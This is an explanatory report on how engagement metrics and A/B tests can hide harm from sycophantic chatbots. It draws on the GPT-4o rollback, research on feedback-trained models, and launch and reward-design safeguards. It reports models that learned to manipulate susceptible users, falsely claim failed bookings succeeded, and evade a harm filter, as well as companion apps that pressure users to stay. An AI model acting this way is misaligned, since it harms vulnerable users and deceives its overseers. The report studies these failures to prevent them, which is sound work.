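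A company rarely knows exactly who is at risk, but a rough category helps. Suppose the heaviest 10% of users include everyone the new version harms. If one in five of these heavy users loses 20 points and the rest gain 1, the group's average falls by 3.2 points.

The loss is even harder to see in retention, because each person can leave only once. Suppose 60% of users normally stay for six months. The new version raises this to 61% for most people but cuts it to 30% for the harmed 2%. Overall retention still rises, to 60.4%. If every harmed user left, it would fall only 0.2 percentage points below the original 60%.

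An A/B test also can't show how many people a change has harmed, because nobody experiences both versions. If 5% of users in each group say they feel worse than a month ago, the change may have affected no one, or it may have harmed 2% of users and helped a different 2%.

### When the harmed users give good ratings

A survey can reveal a loss that people notice, but some users like what is harming them. Suppose a new version of a chatbot is more flattering. Out of every 100 users, 98 still send 10 messages a week and approve of 80% of the answers they rate. The other two have come to depend on the chatbot. They each send 100 messages a week, and their approval rises from 80% to 95%.

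These two people send 17% of all messages (200 of 1,180). If everyone rates the same share of answers, overall approval rises from 80% to 82.5%, and the whole increase comes from the two people the change is harming. Counting each user once shrinks the rise to 0.3 points but doesn't reverse it. If the company breaks its ratings down by how much people use the system, it will find that its heaviest users are also its most satisfied.

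### Training that singles out susceptible users

A model trained on such ratings may learn to treat these users differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated three steps:

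1. The model replied to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, had written their opening situations.
2. Another language model played the users and rated the replies.
3. Training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The researchers built four settings in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
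|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Hearing nothing about the fault | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | Going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the negative consequences |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

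When every simulated user rated in this way, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues thought this setup was unrealistic for therapy, since many people would prefer honest advice, so they made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The background notes for these users contained hints that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the notes for the others described independent people.

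When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise the rest normally. Because the notes showed who it was talking to, the model could earn the highest total rating by giving each type of user a different answer. If it had to answer everyone alike, encouraging harmful behaviour would please 2% of users and annoy the rest, so training would discourage it. The result held even when the notes did not describe the users as gullible.

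Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing standard safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also had a stronger model filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the several versions of the filter they tried was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but training on the remaining borderline conversations still made the model harmful.

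Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed these changes. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples raised models' scores on these tests but didn't fix their behaviour in the therapy setting. A judge model could detect the more obvious harm when given conversations like those in the training data. A company can run that check on its own model, but outsiders usually don't have the conversations.

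The experiment shows that a model can learn to target particular users when ratings reward doing so. It can't show how many real people give such ratings, because the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would like. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in their advice setting unrealistic. Every reply in the simulation also received a score, whereas real users rate very few. However, harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

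### Risky conversations and their ratings on Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might undermine users' own judgement: Claude could give them a false picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over their personal decisions and actions.

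About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of leaving the user with a false picture of reality. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate beliefs about surveillance and persecution. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for about 40% of use, so an average over all conversations gives heavy weight to people at little risk.

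Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average in conversations that showed a user had adopted a false belief, but it was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Users in this last group often expressed regret, so the ratings revealed only the harm that people recognised.

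These findings are correlations. People chose which conversations to rate, and nobody rated the same conversation with the risky replies taken out. Users looking for confirmation may be easier to please. Differences between topics probably don't explain the findings, because Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across topics.

The exact rates are also uncertain. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would come within one level of every human rating except "severe". Estimates for rare categories are especially sensitive to mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, the false alarms alone would exceed the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found.

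The researchers tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and the results were mildly reassuring. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement. Choosing from more replies didn't substantially change the share of risky ones. The reward model didn't favour risky replies, as users seemed to, but it didn't select against them either.

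### Experiments on flattering advice

Researchers have to assign flattering advice at random to find out whether it changes people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in two experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a written dispute and read an AI's verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model in the second experiment had hidden instructions to treat the actions of half the participants as reasonable and justified, and those of the rest as unreasonable and unjustified.

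The table shows how ratings in the live conversations differed between the approving and the disapproving version, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

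People also trusted the approving version more. If a company compared these versions in an A/B test, using quality ratings to decide and return visits as a guardrail, it would probably launch the one that made people less willing to apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants in total.

These effects are causal, but without a neutral version for comparison, it is unclear whether the approving AI made people surer of themselves, the disapproving AI made them doubt themselves, or both. The researchers measured intentions straight after one conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. They also couldn't know who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some people may have been right not to apologise.

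Ordinary chatbots were often as approving as the experimental one. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by writers whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

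Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed the effects, and concluded that anyone can be susceptible. But the experiment was too small to show that everyone is equally susceptible. The margin of error for a difference in effect between two halves of the participants is twice that for the average effect. If the approving version had raised one half's belief in being right by 0.45 points more than the other's, a gap of nearly half the average effect, the experiment would have failed to detect it at least half the time.

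### Companion apps and emotional dependence

Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and a goodbye ends that conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In about 37% of cases, the app replied with emotional pressure, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something the user would miss.

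The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the replies also made them more inclined to stop using the app. A company that counted messages would therefore see a large gain, but might find a loss if it ran a long test of retention. The experiments don't show whether the real apps learned the tactic from user signals or had it written into their instructions.

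Emotional dependence develops over weeks, so it takes longer to study. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace OpenAI's first study of it to the voice mode the company introduced in May 2024 (*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*). OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

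Being assigned personal rather than open-ended conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among people who used it heavily. Whatever their condition, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and they socialised less with other people.

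Only the differences between assigned conditions are clearly causal. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may turn to it more. The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people lonelier, because everyone in it used the chatbot.

In a related paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues analysed over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. We can therefore learn little from the average user in either study about the people most likely to become dependent.

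### Relationship advice in 2026

An overall figure can hide a problem in one area, such as relationship advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April and kept about 639,000 from different users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier judged 9% of these guidance conversations to be sycophantic, but the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality.

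Conversations about relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09). Sycophantic relationship conversations were only about 0.18% of the whole sample (0.06 × 0.12 × 0.25), so a fault in one out of four relationship conversations would barely change a measure of Claude's overall quality.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. People pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects. Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples for its next models. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic does not claim that the new examples caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models.

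OpenAI has found similar faults in ChatGPT. On 29 November 2026, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported on an internal document that an OpenAI employee had given the newspaper. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) cites the document's estimate that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice and that nearly half of these concern conflicts with other people, which would be roughly 7% of all conversations.

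Infobae and Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* report that OpenAI's model behaviour team found that ChatGPT could intensify users' emotions, analysed situations before it had enough context, and gave firm answers to questions nobody could answer, such as whether a partner's feelings would return. Ámbito's *Cerca del 15% de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida* adds that in September OpenAI introduced MentalHealthBench, a set of tests developed with more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries. Among other things, the tests check whether a model asks for enough information and respects the user's right to decide.

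OpenAI has not published the document. The reported figures are based on conversations, so they don't show how many people ask for such advice, how often they return or what they do afterwards. The figures also aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because the two companies may define advice differently.

### How to look for hidden harm

A company should start by breaking its results down by what people use the product for and how heavily they use it, counting each user once. It has to group users by how they behaved before the test. If it groups them by their use during the test, and the new version turns moderate users into heavy ones, the heavy users of the two versions will be different kinds of people and comparing them will mislead.

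Ten topics and five levels of use make 50 groups, and some may seem worse off by chance, so the company should repeat the test for any that do. The test may also find no significant harm in a group only because the group is too small.

Staff also need to read conversations, with users' permission. If 0.076% of conversations carry a severe risk, a random sample of 100 has only a 7% chance of including at least one, and staff would have to read about 3,900 for a 95% chance. They can find problems faster by choosing more conversations about relationships and health, and more very long ones. They should include conversations with good ratings, because Sharma and colleagues found that risky ones were rated above average.

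Messages sent directly to the company can also help identify these users. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some users. The emails were enthusiastic, so a team that searched only for complaints could have overlooked them.

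A company should follow its heavy users for months and compare them with similar users who have a different version of the product. The heaviest users in one month will on average use the product less in the next, because some of them were only temporarily busy or upset. Without the comparison, the company could mistake that fall for a sign that its safeguards work. It should also contact people who stop using the product.

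Privacy limits how well a company can find these users. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not see a user become more dependent from one week to the next. They read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study trends over a year the researchers had to use conversations that people had rated, which may over-represent problems. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive advice.

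A company would learn more from volunteers who agree to long-term study, although people deeply attached to a chatbot may be less willing to join. For everyone else, it can report totals only for large groups and delete the individual records. It should be especially careful with labels that mark a user as lonely or easily influenced, and keep them out of the data used to train or personalise the model, because the simulated therapy chatbot needed only a few such clues to learn whom to manipulate.

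## Deciding whether to launch, and undoing a launch

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users. The update had passed OpenAI's review, which included an A/B test, although some of the company's own testers had doubts.

### The review before the launch

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers prepare such updates by testing many small changes to the training separately, then combining them into one model, which goes through a final review. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidates for the April update. They kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test, where a version that staff called HH did best.

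| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert trials | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Good enough to go on to the A/B test |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users liked it |

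None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The safety tests could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress.

Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

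The A/B test could not settle whether the update was better, because OpenAI had added thumbs ratings to the training as a reward and then used thumbs ratings and similar signals to judge the result. If users reward flattery, the training will produce more of it, and the flattery will look like an improvement in the test. Return visits were not an independent check either. Four employees said users were more likely to come back to HH daily, but people whom Cheng and colleagues gave an approving chatbot also said they were more likely to use it again.

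OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and has since called this the wrong decision.

### Four days in April

The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began the release.
- **Friday 25 April.** The update reached all users.
- **Sunday 27 April.** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
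- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI began to restore an earlier version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

Complaints had started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say OpenAI's most vocal users hated the version that the A/B testers had liked. One possible reason is that a person in a test sees only their own conversations and may think the praise is deserved. After a full release, people can post their conversations and notice that the chatbot praises everyone.

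OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the company had held the update at 5% of users for those four days, it would have reached at most about 25 million people. But a slower release helps only if someone is looking for the fault. The people in the A/B test had already used HH, and their ratings hid the problem.

The rollback did not fully remove the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman, its chief executive, had just described as too sycophantic. OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

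### How separate changes can reverse a preference

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several rewards, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. It believes that the new reward based on thumbs ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main reward scores them 8 and 6, and the thumbs reward scores them 5 and 9. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward a weight of w, the two answers score the same when:

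8 + 5w = 6 + 9w, so w = 0.5

Training favours the flattering answer over the honest one when the thumbs weight is more than half the weight of the main reward. If the main reward has a weight of 1, the threshold is 0.5.

The table shows two changes that are each harmless on their own. One adds the thumbs reward with a weight of 0.4. The other lowers the main weight from 1 to 0.7, perhaps to make room for another reward.

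| Version | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 | 6.0 | Honest |
| Thumbs reward added | 10.0 | 9.6 | Honest |
| Main weight lowered | 5.6 | 4.2 | Honest |
| Both changes | 7.6 | 7.8 | Flattering |

A team that tested each change alone would approve both. It might notice that the thumbs reward had cut the honest answer's lead from 2 points to 0.4, but only if it checked the size of the lead as well as which answer won.

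The thumbs weight at which training starts to favour flattery also varies by question. If someone asks how often to water a fern, a flattering answer might score 2 points lower on the main reward and only 0.5 higher on the thumbs reward, so training would favour it only if the thumbs weight exceeded 4. An updated model can therefore keep giving good answers to ordinary questions, which make up most offline tests, while giving worse answers to people seeking approval.

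This example shows only that OpenAI's explanation is possible. The company called it an early assessment and did not give the weights or compare models trained with and without each change. In its first post, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. All three accounts implicate user feedback but leave the role of the other changes uncertain. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it overall.

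### What the Wall Street Journal reported

GG was already too sycophantic before the thumbs reward was added in April. An internal shift towards training on user feedback may be one reason. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe this shift in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, and say it helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The blogger Low (2025) reprints the newspaper's longer text in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

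ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which is better. People involved in the training told the Journal that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on these choices, collecting millions of them a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

Early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. This could mean that the training mainly improved style, or that the internal tests missed things that matter to users, such as clear explanations. Usage also rose, in what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

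Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, according to the article reprinted by Low. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates. The sources are anonymous, and people who opposed a decision may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. But OpenAI acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April launch.

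By December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena. Altman declared a "code red" and told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that the company should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals.

In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann presents the memo as a push for engagement even at the cost of more sycophancy. The lines he quotes do not fully support that reading. User signals can reveal real faults, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a target for LM Arena does reward success in the kind of user choice on which GPT-4o had done so well.

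### What OpenAI says it optimises ChatGPT for

OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from influencing later models too much. A spokeswoman said the company balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. When Axios asked about the code red for *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025), the company pointed to a post by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who said the aim was to make ChatGPT more capable and expand access while making it "feel even more intuitive and personal".

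OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

The first aim would be a better guide than message counts, but it is hard to measure. HH had done well on return visits, which are easy to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A growth target gives teams a measurable reason to approve a version like HH, though it does not prove that OpenAI would accept harm to reach it. The case for rejecting such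 a version therefore needs its own evidence.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the company restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers. One user told OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, on Reddit that people's strong bonds with GPT-4o were a measure of its success, and that the upgrade had killed off a friend. The same bonds would worry a team looking for emotional dependence, and the team could not tell from a retention figure which view was right.

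OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had made newer models warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates demand among people who could use the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

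ITPro reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal. Users got 15 days' notice, and TechRadar reported renewed anger. The model remained available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so other companies could still build products on it.

Some evidence suggests that later models behave better. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that changes to GPT-5 had reduced replies that broke its mental health guidelines by 65%. These results concern people in distress, and a model could respond better to them while still praising bad business plans. The fall in sycophancy that Anthropic measured in relationship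 advice was in Claude, so it is not evidence about ChatGPT.

### What the lawsuits have and have not established

Families began suing OpenAI in 2025 over deaths and delusions they blame on ChatGPT. A San Francisco court grouped the first 12 cases to proceed together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion that covers eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases by 1 December.

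States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to raise engagement and build dependency. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not be read as eight independent investigations.

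OpenAI disputes the claims. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company denied responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, and said that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports a similar argument in Florida suits over a mass shooting, though those suits concern help with a crime, not flattery.

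Grouping the cases was a procedural step that didn't settle what happened. On 1 December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who didn't yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible. The complaints are allegations, so they don't establish that sycophancy caused any of the deaths or that OpenAI made its models sycophantic on purpose. OpenAI's own account of April 2025 shows that it launched a sycophantic model despite testers' doubts.

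The dates also make it hard to blame that one update. Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, before OpenAI released HH. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old in the Lebanese case, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot introduced dark philosophical ideas to deepen his engagement. If a court accepts their account, the fault was not confined to GPT-4o.

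A case about social media may indicate how courts will treat such claims. In June 2026 a California judge let stand a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge separated harm caused by Instagram's design from harm caused by what people posted there. Lawyers could argue that the weight on a thumbs reward is also a design decision. Meta expects to overturn the ruling on appeal. Courts may also treat chatbots differently, because the company's own model writes the text.

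### When an expert's objection should outweigh a good metric

The Model Behavior team had objected to the way HH treated users, which the test did not measure. A product team may reasonably distrust a tester who says a winning version feels wrong, because experts often misjudge what users will like. But the Model Behavior team had not predicted that users would dislike HH.

A good result can outweigh an objection only if the result would probably have been worse had the objection been right. Suppose that, given the testers' doubts, there is a 30% chance that a new version is seriously sycophantic. Because users enjoy flattery, a sycophantic version has an 80% chance of winning its A/B test, and a sound one only 40%. The chance that a version which wins is sycophantic is:

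(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 46%

With these invented figures, the win makes the objection more likely to be correct, so a team would be wrong to treat the win as reassurance.

The team could test this directly by writing prompts in which the user is plainly wrong, then counting how often each version agrees. To detect a rise in agreement from 10% in the current version to 20% in the new one, they would need about 200 prompts for each version, by the usual sample-size rule (16 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.1²). Staff could write the prompts and grade the answers in a few days, without exposing any users to the new version.

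Waiting has a cost, since users go without whatever the update improves and testers sometimes object to a matter of taste. It is worth delaying a launch when:

chance that the objection is right × cost of a bad launch > cost of the delay

If a bad launch does as much damage as five weeks of delay, a one-week pause is worthwhile whenever an objection to the launch has more than a 20% chance of being right. This assumes that a week is long enough to find the fault. A vague objection therefore justifies a pause to investigate, but not an indefinite veto.

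### A procedure for launching

After the rollback, OpenAI changed its rules to treat false statements, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert trials, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers. In the published rules, OpenAI does not say who decides when expert judgments conflict with the metrics.

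A company could fill that gap with the following procedure:

1. **List the blocking faults before the A/B test.** Each needs a test and a limit, such as how often the model may agree with a false claim. For a chatbot, the list should cover flattery, encouragement of anger or impulsive decisions, and emotional dependence, in long conversations as well as short ones.
2. **Test the combined model.** Compare it with the current version on every blocking fault.
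3. **Let expert testers pause a launch.** They should describe what seems wrong and give examples, and the team should turn these into a direct test.
4. **Give the final decision to someone without a usage target.** A good result on the deciding metric may outweigh a dislike of the new tone. It may not outweigh a failed limit on honesty or safety. If the person overrules an objection, they should record why, so that others can check the reasoning later.
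5. **Announce the change and its known weaknesses.** OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Users who know that something has changed can report problems more precisely.

Volunteers in an early trial can help find faults, but their approval is weak evidence for launching. People who sign up to try a new chatbot may like it more than most users would, and lonely or vulnerable users may not volunteer.

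### Monitoring the release and rolling it back

Once a release begins, the team should repeat the sycophancy test on the live system, because the system prompt and users' stored memories can change how the model behaves. The team should also keep checking real conversations and messages from users, including the enthusiastic ones.

Developers need the same measurements for the old version. After launching GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate is useful for judging how many people may need help, but without an equivalent for GPT-4o, it's impossible to tell from it whether the new model made attachment more or less common. Keeping a holdout group of users on the old version would provide the comparison.

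The team should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback and who can order one at a weekend. In April 2025, changing the system prompt reduced much of the harm within hours, while restoring the older model took another day. A new prompt is a useful stopgap, but staff should run the blocking tests on it too, because an instruction to flatter less may make the model needlessly harsh.

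A company also needs to know which version to go back to. If OpenAI had already run a sycophancy test on its earlier models, it could have seen how sycophantic GG was and weighed that against the gains in mathematics and coding. A company should therefore run each new test on the versions it keeps in reserve. It should also exclude ratings collected during a faulty release from the next round of training, because they may teach the model the same behaviour again.

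Undoing a launch gets harder with time. HH was live for only a few days, so OpenAI could replace it almost overnight. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for over a year when OpenAI first removed it, and some people relied on it for their work or felt it was a friend. A company retiring a model like that should announce the end date well in advance, help people move their work, and offer support to those who treat the model as a companion. If the model is putting users in danger, the company has to change its behaviour immediately, even if the notice period hasn't ended.

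## Correcting the signal

When a company rolls back a faulty update, the signals that produced it stay in place, and the next round of training can bring the fault back. To prevent this, the company has to change what it rewards or how it checks the result.

### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

If a company adds several rewards together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. In the earlier example of a bad business plan, the honest answer scored 8 on the main reward and 5 on the thumbs reward, while the flattering answer scored 6 and 9. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins 15 to 13.

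The company can rule out this trade by setting a minimum for the main reward and using the thumbs reward only to choose among answers that meet it.

| Rule | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | 13 | 15 | Flattering |
| Main reward of at least 7, then highest thumbs reward | Passes, 5 | Fails | Honest |
| Main reward of at least 5, then highest thumbs reward | Passes, 5 | Passes, 9 | Flattering |

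A minimum of 7 on the main reward rules out the flattering answer however much users like it, but a minimum of 5 has no effect. The constraint also gives no credit for quality above the minimum, so an answer that scores 7.1 on the main reward and 6 on thumbs would beat one that scores 10 and 5.9.

A company can apply the same rule to whole versions. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, a minimum helpfulness score of 1.5 would have blocked both versions trained on hearts, while a minimum of 1.4 would have blocked only the aggressive one.

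Engineers can also build the constraint into training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called Safe RLHF (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). It uses people's comparisons to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. The language model then learns to:

maximise average helpfulness − β × KL divergence, while keeping average harm at or below a limit

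Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The training software usually enforces the limit by adjusting the weight on harm during training, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains. If the limit is 0.2 and average harm is 0.5, the weight rises until harm comes down. The company therefore chooses how much harm to accept instead of guessing which weight will produce it.

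The same paper describes a constraint that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 to stop a model from exploiting its reward model. Engineers first train the model without a limit and find the proxy score at which a more trusted measure peaks. They then train again, but only up to that score. The 65% cap on win rates that Meta's team set for its AI characters is a simpler limit of this kind.

A constraint that limits only average harm can still allow severe harm to a small group of users. If harm is scored from 0 to 10 and the average must not exceed 0.2, a model that does no harm to 98% of users and the maximum harm to the other 2% meets the limit. Some newer methods constrain the whole distribution of harm, and a company can also set separate limits for groups it knows to be at risk.

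Another weakness of the usual method, according to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), is that it mathematically guarantees the harm limit only for an average over training, not for the single model a company releases. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit.

Finally, the harm score is also a proxy, so a model trained against it can shift towards harms the score misses. Williams and colleagues' booking model did this when a filter caught its lies.

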